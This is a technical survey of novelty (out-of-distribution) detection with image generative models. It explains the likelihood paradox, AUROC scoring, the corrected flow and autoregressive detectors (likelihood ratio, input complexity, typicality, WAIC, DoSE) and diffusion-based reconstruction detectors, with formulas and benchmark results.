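# Diffusion models as novelty detectors, compared with corrected flow and autoregressive baselines

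## What is being compared, and how is a detector scored?

Novelty detection, usually called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in machine learning, means deciding whether an input comes from the same distribution as a model's training data. It matters because neural networks often give confident answers to inputs unlike anything in their training. A detector placed in front of a classifier can flag these inputs so that the system can abstain or hand the case to a person. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed fitting a probability density to the training inputs and refusing to predict wherever that density is low.

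Deep generative models, networks that learn a distribution over images well enough to produce new ones, seemed to make Bishop's proposal workable for photographs. But when raw density was the only criterion, the proposal failed on cases that look easy to a human. Some researchers kept the older flow and autoregressive models and corrected their likelihoods. Others computed different quantities from diffusion models and reported better results. Whether those gains are real depends a good deal on how researchers run the tests.

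### The task and its test pairs

In the unsupervised version of the task, the builder of a detector has only unlabelled in-distribution (ID) data, meaning samples from the distribution that the detector should accept. Outliers, which are inputs from any other distribution, appear only in the final test. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) uses the now common notation "A vs B" for a test in which A supplies the ID data, B supplies the outliers, and the builder must construct the detector from knowledge of A alone. CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and SVHN vs CIFAR-10 are therefore separate tests.

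The rule covers calibration as well as training. A detector gives each input an outlier score, with higher values meaning more foreign, and someone has to set the scale and threshold. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) uses a calibration set of held-out ID images to find the usual mean and spread of two different measurements, so that the two can be added on a common scale. The same images can be used to set a threshold. If 5% of them score above it, roughly one in twenty ordinary inputs will raise a false alarm, whatever the outliers look like. The calibration images can't be used to estimate the share of outliers the detector misses, so benchmarks need a dataset B.

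Most of the evidence comes from a few public image datasets. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, such as frogs, horses, ships and trucks. CIFAR-100 has the same format and look but a hundred other classes. SVHN contains house-number digits cropped from street photographs, CelebA contains celebrity faces, and Textures contains surfaces and patterns. Javid and colleagues use each of the first four in turn as ID data against the other three, which makes twelve pairs, and use Textures as a further source of outliers.

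CIFAR-10 vs SVHN is a far shift because the outliers differ from the ID data in overall appearance. SVHN images show a few digits on a fairly plain background, while CIFAR-10 images show more cluttered scenes. CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 is a near shift, where mainly the classes differ. A detector that responds only to contrast or smoothness could do very well on the far pair and barely separate the near one. Near shifts are a real problem for a system that should abstain, because a ten-class classifier shown an animal from outside its classes will still name one of them, and the photograph's overall appearance won't reveal the mistake.

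### Three families of generative model

A detector computes its score from a trained generative model, called its backbone. A CIFAR-sized image is a list of 3,072 integers between 0 and 255 (32 × 32 pixels, three colour channels each), and the backbone defines a probability or a density over all such lists.

Autoregressive models do this one value at a time. In the PixelRNN and PixelCNN networks of van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu (2016), in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, the network takes the pixels row by row and outputs, for each colour value, a probability for every one of the 256 possibilities given everything that came before. The probability of the whole image is the product

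$$p(x)=\prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

This likelihood is exact because the network outputs every factor directly. Generating an image is slow because each pixel can be generated only after the previous ones. Scoring a finished image is faster, at least with PixelCNN, which computes all the factors in parallel.

A flow learns an invertible function $f$ that turns an image into a latent vector $z$ of the same length, and training pushes these vectors towards a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the image:

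$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z(f(x))+\log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The first term measures how probable the latent vector is, and the second, the volume term, measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. The determinant in the volume term would take a great deal of computation for an arbitrary function of 3,072 variables, so designers build $f$ from layers that make it easy to calculate. An affine coupling layer, for example, copies half of its input unchanged and uses that half to compute a scale and a shift for the other half, so the log-determinant is the sum of the log-scales. Most detection papers use Glow, a flow that Diederik Kingma and Prafulla Dhariwal published in 2018.

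A flow computes an exact density over continuous values, but pixels are integers, and this density can grow without limit by forming spikes at the integer values. The usual remedy is to add uniform noise to the pixels. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) showed that the average log-density on the noisy pixels is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of a corresponding discrete model, so flows and autoregressive models can be compared on one scale.

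Diffusion models learn to remove noise. Training mixes an image $x$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to give $x_t=\alpha_t x+\beta_t\epsilon$, where the size of $\beta_t$ relative to $\alpha_t$ sets the noise level. At the lowest levels the image is almost intact, and at the highest only noise remains. The network $D$ receives $x_t$ and the level, and it learns to estimate the clean image (or, equivalently, the noise) with the smallest squared error. To generate an image, one starts from pure noise and works down through the levels. The best possible estimate is the average of all the clean images that could lie behind $x_t$, each weighted by how likely it is, and a classical identity, Tweedie's formula, connects this average to the gradient of the log density of the noisy images:

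$$\nabla\log p_t(x_t)=\frac{\alpha_t D(x_t,t)-x_t}{\beta_t^2}.$$

Researchers call this gradient the score. It points from the noisy image towards regions where noisy training images are denser, and a trained denoiser supplies it at every noise level. This score is a vector and differs from a detector's outlier score, although several diffusion detectors compute their outlier score from it.

Diffusion models have two likelihoods. The first is known only through a variational bound, which gives a lower limit on the log-likelihood but not its exact value. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (DDPM; Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) trained on a weighted version of this bound. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) introduced the second by replacing the random denoising process with a deterministic differential equation that has the same distribution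 of noisy images at each noise level. Following an image along this path while tracking the change in volume gives an exact likelihood, as in a flow, and *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) accordingly classes the equation as a continuous normalizing flow. The calculation is exact for the equation's own density, but *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) points out that the ordinary training objective does not guarantee that this density is close to that of the data if the network's score deviates from the true one.

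### Bits per dimension, and the failure of raw likelihood

Papers usually report the negative log-likelihood (NLL) in bits per dimension, which for these images is $-\log_2 p(x)/3072$. Lower values mean a more probable image. This is the average number of bits per colour value that a lossless compressor built on the model would need. A model that treated all 256 values as equally likely would need 8 bits. On CIFAR-10, *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) lists Glow at 3.35, the later flow Flow++ at 3.08, and the original DDPM at 3.70. DDPM did worse than Glow on this measure, even though Ho and colleagues reported record image quality for it. Theis and colleagues had argued years before that likelihood and the visual quality of a model's samples are largely independent in high dimensions. The quality of diffusion models' images is therefore no reason to expect their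 likelihoods to work well for detection.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that a generative model can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to images like those it was trained on. A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 had an average NLL of 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on SVHN digits. Over 3,072 dimensions, that is a gap of about 3,300 bits per image in favour of SVHN. Histograms showed that the whole SVHN distribution had shifted, so a few odd images cannot account for the lower average. The same reversal appeared with FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) as the training set and MNIST (handwritten digits) as the unfamiliar one, at 2.958 against 1.833, and again with CelebA and SVHN. It also appeared in PixelCNN and in variational autoencoders, another family of generative model.

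Several obvious remedies did not help. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows barely changed the result. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because SVHN's likelihood stayed above CIFAR-10's throughout. SVHN also stayed ahead when the volume term was fixed to be the same for every image. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension. However, a Glow trained on SVHN does not give CIFAR-10 images the higher likelihood.

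Three explanations are in circulation, and they do not exclude one another.

- **Image complexity.** Simple images need few bits whatever they depict, and Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, found in five flow architectures that simplifying an image moves its latent vector into a denser region.
- **Density against probability mass.** A region can have a high density and so little volume that the model practically never samples from it, an idea that Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, illustrate with a Gaussian whose density peaks at the centre while its samples lie in a distant shell (about 55 standard deviations out in 3,072 dimensions).
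- **Estimation error.** The learned density may simply be wrong away from the training data, and Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, cite evidence that the convolutional layers of flows fix on local pixel patterns which outliers can share.

The corrected baselines, detectors that adjust or supplement the likelihood of a generative model, mostly start from the first or the second of these.

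### AUROC by hand

Nearly every paper in this area reports AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". One can ignore the curve. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen outlier gets a higher outlier score than a randomly chosen ID input, with ties counting half. Suppose a detector gives three ID images the scores 1, 2 and 4, and three outliers the scores 3, 5 and 6. That makes nine pairs to check:

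| Is the outlier's score higher? | ID image, score 1 | ID image, score 2 | ID image, score 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier, score 3 | yes | yes | no |
| Outlier, score 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Outlier, score 6 | yes | yes | yes |

The outlier scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so changing the 6 to 600 would make no difference. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors that measure in different units. It is not an accuracy rate, because it does not set a threshold. With a threshold of 4.5, this detector catches two of the three outliers and raises no false alarms; lowering the threshold to 2.5 catches all three but wrongly rejects one of the three ID images.

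If we negate every score, the ID images have −1, −2 and −4, and the outliers have −3, −5 and −6. The outlier now scores higher in only one of the nine pairs, −3 against −4, so the AUROC is 1/9, or about 0.11. Negating the scores always turns an AUROC of $a$ into $1-a$, and random guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC far below 0.5 therefore means that the detector separates the two groups well but ranks them in the wrong order.

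Heng and colleagues measured just such a value. They trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, took the NLL from its variational bound as the outlier score, and obtained an AUROC of 0.091 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN. In about 91 of 100 random pairs, the house number came out as more probable than the CIFAR-10 photograph. (Measurements of diffusion likelihoods in other papers differ, sometimes widely.)

Flipping the sign of the score would give 0.909, but the unsupervised rule forbids it, because someone who holds only CIFAR-10 images can learn that the flip helps only by looking at SVHN. The flipped detector would also accept random noise as an ordinary photograph. Osada and colleagues found that flows trained on CIFAR-10 map images of fine-grained random noise far from the centre of the latent space, where the density is low, and the flipped detector treats low likelihood as a sign of familiarity.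 Flipping would also make a model trained on SVHN mistake CIFAR-10 images for familiar ones, which its raw likelihood does not do.

A legitimate alternative is to treat both unusually high and unusually low values as suspicious, since the calibration set shows which values are usual. Several detectors in both groups do this. There are also milder ways of using the outliers to build the detector, such as trying ten noise levels on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and reporting the one with the highest AUROC.

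## How do the corrected flow and autoregressive detectors work?

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers published five corrections that each add information to the raw likelihood. The likelihood ratio and input complexity subtract the log-likelihood of a cruder model. The typicality test measures how far a likelihood lies from its usual value, WAIC measures how much several copies of a model disagree, and DoSE breaks the likelihood into parts. For several of these methods, other groups later measured AUROCs quite different from those the inventors reported.

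### Likelihood ratio

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied how a program that identifies bacteria from short DNA sequences could abstain on classes missing from its training data. They trained an autoregressive model on 250-letter sequences from ten known classes, but its likelihood separated these from classes discovered later with an AUROC of only 0.626. The likelihood mostly followed the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which can be similar in unrelated bacteria.

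A similar effect occurs in images. Under a PixelCNN++ (an improved PixelCNN) trained on FashionMNIST, an image's log-likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its proportion of black pixels. Images of handwritten digits have more black pixels than images of coats, so the model assigns them a higher likelihood.

The correction assumes that every input $x$ has a background part $x_B$ and a semantic part $x_S$, and that the two are independent, so that $p(x)=p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$. Nobody has to mark which pixels belong to which part. Instead, Ren and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on damaged copies of the training data, in which a random fraction of the values (10 to 20% in most of their experiments) gave way to other random values. The damage breaks up shapes but leaves the overall statistics more or less in place, so the second network, the background model $p_0$, learns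 mainly those statistics. With higher values meaning more foreign, the outlier score is

$$S_{\text{ratio}}(x)=\log p_0(x)-\log p(x).$$

If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels, leaving only the difference on the semantic part. The full model should assign a much higher likelihood than the background model to a familiar garment, because only the full model was trained on intact sleeves and collars. Neither model has much of an advantage on a digit. The histograms fitted this account, with the log-ratio of the full model to the background model mostly positive for clothes and clustered around zero for digits.

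With PixelCNN++, the AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 on FashionMNIST vs MNIST and from 0.095 to 0.931 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN. *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) obtained slightly lower values with its own PixelCNN++. On the DNA data, the AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.755. The method requires training a second model and deciding how much to corrupt the data, which Ren and colleagues did using other outlier data.

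For this to work, two things must be true of the outliers. First, the two models must assign similar likelihoods to the outlier's background, which training does not guarantee because both models learned about backgrounds only from ID images. Second, what the full model learned about ID shapes must be of little use on the outlier. This is plausible when a model trained on clothes is tested on digits. It is much less plausible when a model trained on CIFAR-10 is tested on CIFAR-100 animals, since fur, legs and grass look much the same in both datasets, and the full model may beat the background model by a similar margin on either. Ren and colleagues saw something like this in their DNA data, where the bacteria genetically closest to the known classes tended to be the hardest to detect. Their two main image tests both used outliers that were very different from the training images.

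### Input complexity

A file compressor can replace the background model. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, arrived at this idea by testing how much likelihood depends on simplicity alone. They simplified images of uniform random noise in steps, averaging over larger and larger blocks of pixels until each image was a single colour. A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 assigned the images a higher likelihood at every step, although none of them looked like a photograph.

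They also compressed images from twelve datasets and compared the file sizes with the log-likelihoods. For models trained on CIFAR-10 the correlation lay between −0.90 and −0.96, depending on the model and the compressor. File size by itself, with no generative model at all, gave an AUROC of 0.077 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, almost the same wrong ordering as Glow's 0.083. (*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) later reported that diffusion likelihoods depend on complexity too.)

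The correction subtracts the file size from the NLL:

$$S_{\text{complexity}}(x)=\mathrm{NLL}(x)-L(x),$$

where $L(x)$ is the length of the losslessly compressed image in bits, divided by 3,072, so that both terms are in bits per dimension. This is again a likelihood ratio. A compressor that turns an image into a file of $b$ bits behaves like a probability model that assigns the image $2^{-b}$, and Serrà and colleagues treat it as a universal model, one that suits no kind of picture in particular. The score with its sign reversed is the number of bits per colour value that the trained model saves over the compressor. The saving should be largest on the kind of image that the model has studied.

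The numbers below are invented. The top two rows show a model trained on CIFAR-10, and the bottom two show a model trained on SVHN.

| Training data | Image to score | NLL | PNG size | NLL − PNG size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 photograph (ID) | 3.5 | 6.0 | −2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN digit (outlier) | 2.3 | 3.9 | −1.6 |
| SVHN | SVHN digit (ID) | 2.1 | 3.9 | −1.8 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 photograph (outlier) | 4.0 | 6.0 | −2.0 |

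In the upper half, the digit has the lower NLL, so a detector using raw likelihood would accept it before the photograph. But the model needs 2.5 fewer bits than PNG for the photograph and only 1.6 fewer for the digit, so the digit gets the higher outlier score and the corrected detector flags it. The threshold has to come from ID calibration images. Serrà and colleagues mention zero as a natural threshold, since a positive score means that the compressor needs fewer bits than the model, but PNG compresses so poorly in this example that both images score well below zero.

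In the lower half, the correction makes detection worse. Raw likelihood would have easily flagged the photograph, which scores 4.0 against the digit's 2.1. But the photograph's PNG file is so much larger that the subtraction lowers its score to −2.0, below the digit's −1.8, and the detector accepts it as the more familiar image.

Both outcomes follow from one inequality. The outlier gets the higher score exactly when

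$$\mathrm{NLL}_{\text{outlier}}-\mathrm{NLL}_{\text{ID}}>L_{\text{outlier}}-L_{\text{ID}}.$$

This condition holds in the upper half of the table (−1.2 > −2.1) but fails in the lower half (1.9 > 2.1), where the photograph's NLL would have had to exceed 4.2. To detect a complex outlier, the model must therefore use more extra bits to encode it than the compressor does. Serrà and colleagues assume that this will happen, reasoning that a universal compressor copes better with complex unfamiliar images than a specialised model does. Their experiments give this assumption some support. Models trained on the simple images of FashionMNIST separated CIFAR-10 photographs almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.998 or higher. They did not train a model on SVHN, so they left the case in the lower half of the table untested.

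On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 with Glow and from 0.083 to 0.929 with PixelCNN++, using FLIF, a modern image compressor. Serrà and colleagues describe the score as parameter-free because it needs no second training run and no tuning, but the choice of compressor has a large effect. With PNG, both models reached only 0.787. On FashionMNIST vs MNIST, Glow scored 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000, which is about chance. They also reported that larger models detect better, with Glow going from 0.783 to 0.950 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN when its depth doubled. That comparison nominally uses PNG throughout, but the paper elsewhere lists the larger model at 0.787 with PNG and 0.950 with FLIF, so most of the apparent gain probably comes from the compressor.

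The near-shift result also overstates how well the method detects new classes. Glow with FLIF reached an AUROC of 0.736 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, a hard pair, but Serrà and colleagues took their ID scores from the training images. When they used CIFAR-10's own test images as the outliers, the AUROC was 0.618. A good part of the 0.736 therefore reflects the difference between images the model had trained on and images it had not, not a change of class. PixelCNN++ showed little of this effect (0.514 for the test images), but its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was only 0.535.

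Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, found a real example of a complex outlier that the input complexity correction misses. They tested variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short latent code and decode it again. For one trained on CIFAR-10, raw likelihood separated random noise from photographs perfectly, but correcting for input complexity with PNG lowered the AUROC to 0.032. The autoencoder's NLL was only 1.86 bits per dimension higher for noise than for photographs, compared with 5.33 for Glow and 6.60 for PixelCNN, and the difference in file size outweighed this smaller gap.

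Their own score, likelihood regret, is a variant for this family of models. An autoencoder's encoder maps the image $x$ to the settings $\tau(x)$ of a distribution over latent codes, and $\mathcal{L}(x;\tau)$ is the resulting lower bound on the log-likelihood. The score is

$$S_{\text{regret}}(x)=\max_{\tau}\mathcal{L}(x;\tau)-\mathcal{L}(x;\tau(x)),$$

the improvement available from tuning the code to this one image while the decoder stays fixed. A trained encoder should already be close to the best code for familiar images and further from it for foreign ones. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN the AUROC rose from 0.161 to 0.876. The narrow latent code is essential here, because it limits how far the tuning can go. When Xiao and colleagues let the decoder adapt as well, the model could fit almost any single image, and the AUROC fell to 0.195. Flows and ordinary autoregressive models have no such bottleneck.

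### Typicality test

The two subtraction methods still treat a high likelihood as a good sign once they have removed the right amount from it. Nalisnick and colleagues gave up that assumption. In line with their distinction between density and probability mass, they treated an input with a far higher likelihood than usual as no less suspicious than one with a far lower likelihood. For a batch of $M$ inputs, which may be a single one, their outlier score is

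$$S_{\text{typical}}(x_1,\dots,x_M)=\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{NLL}(x_m)-\overline{\mathrm{NLL}}_{\text{train}}\right|.$$

In theory the last term should be the model's entropy, which is its average NLL on samples it generates. Nalisnick and colleagues tried that and found that the average NLL over the training images detected outliers better. To set the threshold, they drew 50 random batches of size $M$ from held-out ID images, scored each batch, and took the 99th percentile of the scores. About one ID batch in a hundred should then raise a false alarm. The test requires no second model and no data other than ID data.

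Batch size makes a great difference. Glow's average NLL is 3.46 on CIFAR-10 and 2.39 on SVHN. Suppose the NLLs of individual CIFAR-10 photographs have a standard deviation of 0.6 (an invented figure). An average SVHN digit then lies 1.8 standard deviations below the CIFAR-10 mean, as do a fair number of plain CIFAR-10 photographs. The mean NLL of ten photographs has a standard deviation of only $0.6/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.19$, so the mean of ten average digits lies more than five standard deviations below the CIFAR-10 mean.

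With Glow and CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the test flagged 42% of two-image SVHN batches and all ten-image SVHN batches, with false alarms on 1% of ID batches. These are detection rates at one fixed threshold, but Serrà and colleagues listed the 42% as 0.420 in a table of AUROCs, where it looks worse than guessing. They also calculated a single-image version of the test, which reached AUROCs of 0.845 with Glow and 0.832 with PixelCNN++ on the same pair of datasets. Only the single-image version suits a system that must judge each input separately, because a batch helps only if everything in it comes from the same source.

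The test seems to respond only to a difference between the outliers' average NLL and the ID average. An ordinary t-test for a difference in means did as well as the purpose-built test, flagging 44% of the two-image SVHN batches. When the averages coincide, larger batches help little. With CIFAR-100 as the outliers, the test flagged only about 20% of batches even when each contained 150 images.

The results were worse still with CelebA. Under a Glow trained on those faces, the NLLs of CelebA, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 all peaked at nearly the same value, and the CIFAR images as a whole lay closer to the training average than the held-out faces did. Any threshold strict enough to catch the outliers would have rejected the faces as well. The results also depend on the backbone. With FashionMNIST as the ID data and NotMNIST (letters in various typefaces) as the outliers, the test flagged every batch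 of 25 images with Glow but only 1% of them with PixelCNN.

### WAIC

The earliest correction is also the hardest to explain. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, started from estimation error: a single trained model may assign an outlier a high likelihood by accident, and another model trained on the same data may not. They trained five Glows on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights and penalised inputs on which the five disagreed. If $p_k$ is the density of the $k$-th model, the outlier score is

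$$S_{\text{WAIC}}(x)=\mathrm{Var}_k[\log p_k(x)]-\mathrm{Mean}_k[\log p_k(x)].$$

This is the negative of what Choi and colleagues call WAIC, after the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion, which statisticians use to estimate how well a model will predict new data. In the original theory, the models are samples from a Bayesian posterior, the range of models that remain plausible given the data. The five Glows are a substitute for those samples that takes less computation.

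Replacing a single Glow with the ensemble raised the AUROC from 0.075 to 1.000 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and from 0.756 to 0.997 on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA. For variational autoencoders trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC against MNIST rose from 0.423 to 0.766.

The variance must be responsible for the jump on SVHN, since averaging the likelihoods of five Glows had barely changed the ordering in other experiments. A small disagreement between the models would be enough. SVHN's average lead of about 3,300 bits per image equals 2,290 nats (the same quantity in natural logarithms). If the five models agree closely on CIFAR-10, a standard deviation of only 48 nats on an SVHN image cancels that lead, because 48² is about 2,300. Spread over 3,072 dimensions, that is roughly 0.02 bits per dimension. However, the result depends on the unit, which the formula doesn't show, because a change of unit scales the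 variance by the square of the factor that scales the mean. With the same formula in bits per dimension, the models would have to differ by more than a whole bit per dimension to cancel the lead.

Choi and colleagues said that WAIC should not work. They fitted an ensemble of Gaussians to samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian and computed WAIC at different distances from the centre. WAIC was highest at the centre, where samples almost never land, and fell steadily with distance, just as likelihood does. Since Glow maps SVHN digits closer to the centre of its latent space than CIFAR-10 photographs, WAIC should have accepted the digits as familiar. In the actual Glow ensemble, the distance of the latent vectors from the centre varied more between models for SVHN and CelebA than for CIFAR-10. That explains the larger variance, but it remained unclear why the five models diverged on those images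 in particular.

WAIC works only if the five models' likelihoods vary more on outliers than on ID images, by enough to offset any higher average likelihood the outliers receive. A mistake that all five models share adds nothing to the variance. Networks with the same architecture, training data and objective could easily share a bias towards smooth images, and the ensemble would then be as wrong as each of its members. Nalisnick and colleagues trained five Glows of their own and could not reproduce the SVHN result.

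### DoSE

In *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) re-examined the faces on which the typicality test had failed. Quite different values of a flow's latent term and volume term can add up to the same log-likelihood. Suppose, with invented values, that a face usually has a latent term of −6 and a volume term of +3, while a CIFAR-10 photograph has −4 and +1. Both add up to −3, so no test on the likelihood can separate them, however large the batch, but a test on either term alone could. When Morningstar and colleagues plotted the two terms for a Glow trained on CelebA, the CIFAR-10 images separated from the faces.

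Their method, DoSE, computes several such statistics $T_1,\dots,T_D$ for every training image and estimates how common each value is. It does so with a kernel density estimate, which works like a smoothed histogram: it places a small bell curve $\phi$ of width $h_d$ on the value of each of the $n$ training images and averages the curves. The outlier score adds up how rare the new input's values are:

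$$S_{\text{DoSE}}(x)=-\sum_{d=1}^{D}\log q_d(T_d(x)),\qquad q_d(t)=\frac{1}{n h_d}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi\!\left(\frac{t-T_d(x_i)}{h_d}\right).$$

Unusually high and unusually low values of a statistic both raise the DoSE score. If the log-likelihood were the only statistic, DoSE would be close to a single-image typicality test. Morningstar and colleagues used three statistics for Glow (the log-likelihood, the latent term and the volume term) and five for variational autoencoders. DoSE is named after the density of states in physics, which describes how many configurations of a system share a given energy.

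Adding the logarithms treats the statistics as independent, but they cannot be, because one is the sum of the other two. A second version therefore replaces the separate estimates with a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training values of all the statistics jointly. Both versions work with an already trained model and need no outlier data.

Someone still has to choose the statistics. Morningstar and colleagues derived an upper bound on the probability that an ID input counts as atypical, and they hoped to use it to select the most informative statistics. Several came out about equal, so they combined them. The bound covers only ID inputs, so it applies to false alarms and can't be used to predict how many outliers the detector will miss. That depends on how many outliers have a rare value in at least one of the chosen statistics.

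The two terms worked well for the faces. On CelebA vs CIFAR-10, Glow's raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.404 and the single-image typicality test reached 0.634, while DoSE reached 0.861 with the kernel estimates and 0.949 with the support vector machine. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, the likelihood scored 0.064 and the two versions of DoSE scored 0.973 and 0.955. In the reverse direction, SVHN vs CIFAR-10, the likelihood needs no correction and scored 0.990 by itself. DoSE scored only slightly lower, at 0.988 and 0.962.

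On CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, however, both versions of DoSE had AUROCs of about 0.57, against 0.520 for the raw likelihood. The three statistics differ little between classes when the photographs look broadly alike. Both versions did even worse at detecting CIFAR-10 photographs turned upside down, with AUROCs of 0.533 and 0.523. On CelebA, where the faces are upright and centred, they detected inverted images with AUROCs of 0.983 and 0.998.

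## What do diffusion detectors measure?

A trained denoiser can process any image, familiar or not. Each run gives a cleaned-up image and the score at the chosen noise level. Further runs show how the score changes as the noise level rises to pure noise, or how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input. Diffusion detectors differ in which of these quantities they turn into an outlier score. Some also need a separate denoiser trained for every ID dataset, while others use one for all of them.

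### Reconstruction error

Detection by reconstruction is older than diffusion models. An autoencoder trained only on faces should reproduce a face well from its short code and a house number badly. But the right code length is hard to choose. If the code is too short, faces come out badly too, and if it is too long, the network learns to copy any image. *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (Graham, Nachev and colleagues, 2022) uses the noise in a diffusion model as an adjustable bottleneck. With little noise, the model can work from most of the image, and with full noise, it produces a new image unrelated to the input. Users can choose a noise level in between without retraining the network.

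Their detector, DDPM-OOD, tries a hundred settings. For each noise level $t$, it adds noise to the test image $x$, denoises the result step by step into a clean image $\hat x_t$, and measures the distance between $\hat x_t$ and $x$ in two ways. One is the mean squared error over the pixels. The other is LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares the activations the two images produce inside a pretrained image classifier. The outlier score is the average of all 200 distances after standardisation:

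$$S_{\text{DDPM-OOD}}(x)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{t}\sum_{d}\frac{d(x,\hat x_t)-\mu_{d,t}}{\sigma_{d,t}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of noise levels, $d$ indexes the two distances, and $\mu_{d,t}$ and $\sigma_{d,t}$ are the mean and standard deviation of that distance on held-out ID images. Without standardisation, the highest noise levels would dominate the average, because at those levels the reconstructions of even ID images are quite different from the originals.

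LMD, short for "Lift, Map, Detect", removes part of the image instead of adding noise to all of it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*, cover some of the pixels with a mask and let a diffusion model fill the hole. This task is called inpainting, and diffusion models can do it without extra training. If $m$ is 1 on the visible pixels and 0 on the hidden ones, the outlier score from one reconstruction is

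$$S_{\text{LMD}}(x)=d\big(x,\ \mathrm{Inpaint}(m\odot x)\big),$$

and the method makes several reconstructions of each image. With a mask over the middle of a face, a model trained on faces should draw something close to the missing nose and mouth. With the same mask over a house number, it should draw something that belongs in a face, a long way from the missing digit.

Both detectors need a model trained on the ID data, because they work only if the model pulls every image towards that data. A model trained on many kinds of images might restore the outliers too.

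### Why easy outliers can have the lower error

Reconstruction error also depends on how hard an image is to denoise. Almost any smoothing will denoise a plain wall, but fur is hard to recover even for a model trained only on fur. Javid and colleagues, who use reconstruction error as one half of their detector DUO, separated the two influences.

Let $D_p$ be the best possible denoiser for the ID distribution $p$, and $D_q$ the best possible one for the outlier distribution $q$. The detector only has an approximation of $D_p$, and $D_q$ is there for the analysis. For an outlier $x$ with noisy version $x_t$, the reconstruction error splits into two parts:

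$$x-D_p(x_t)=\big(x-D_q(x_t)\big)+\big(D_q(x_t)-D_p(x_t)\big).$$

The first bracket is the error that remains even with the right denoiser. It averages to zero over all the outliers that could lie behind $x_t$, since $D_q(x_t)$ is their average. The cross term therefore vanishes when one squares both sides and takes the expectation. Subtracting the average error on ID images gives the gap between the two groups:

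$$\Delta(t)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\|x-D_q(x_t)\|^2-\mathbb{E}_p\|x-D_p(x_t)\|^2}_{\text{difference in denoising difficulty}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\|D_q(x_t)-D_p(x_t)\|^2}_{\text{mismatch}\ \ge\ 0}.$$

A novelty detector should respond to the mismatch, which is the extra error from using the wrong denoiser. By Tweedie's formula, the mismatch equals $\beta_t^4/\alpha_t^2$ times the average squared distance between the scores of the two distributions, so it is never negative. The difference in difficulty can have either sign. If the outliers are easier to denoise by more than the mismatch, $\Delta(t)$ is negative, so the outliers have lower reconstruction error on average and the detector ranks them as more familiar than the ID images.

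An example with one-pixel images shows this. Suppose the ID values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outliers have the same mean but variance 0.25, like pictures with less contrast. The noisy value is an equal mixture, $x_t=\sqrt{0.5}\,x+\sqrt{0.5}\,\epsilon$. The best ID denoiser multiplies $x_t$ by 0.71, while the best denoiser for the outliers would multiply it by 0.28. The average squared error on ID values is 0.50. On outliers, their own denoiser would have an error of 0.20, and using the ID denoiser instead adds a mismatch of 0.11. The total of 0.31 is still well below 0.50. Javid and colleagues show that the same happens at every noise level if both distributions are zero-mean Gaussians and the outliers vary less than the ID data in some directions and no more in any other.

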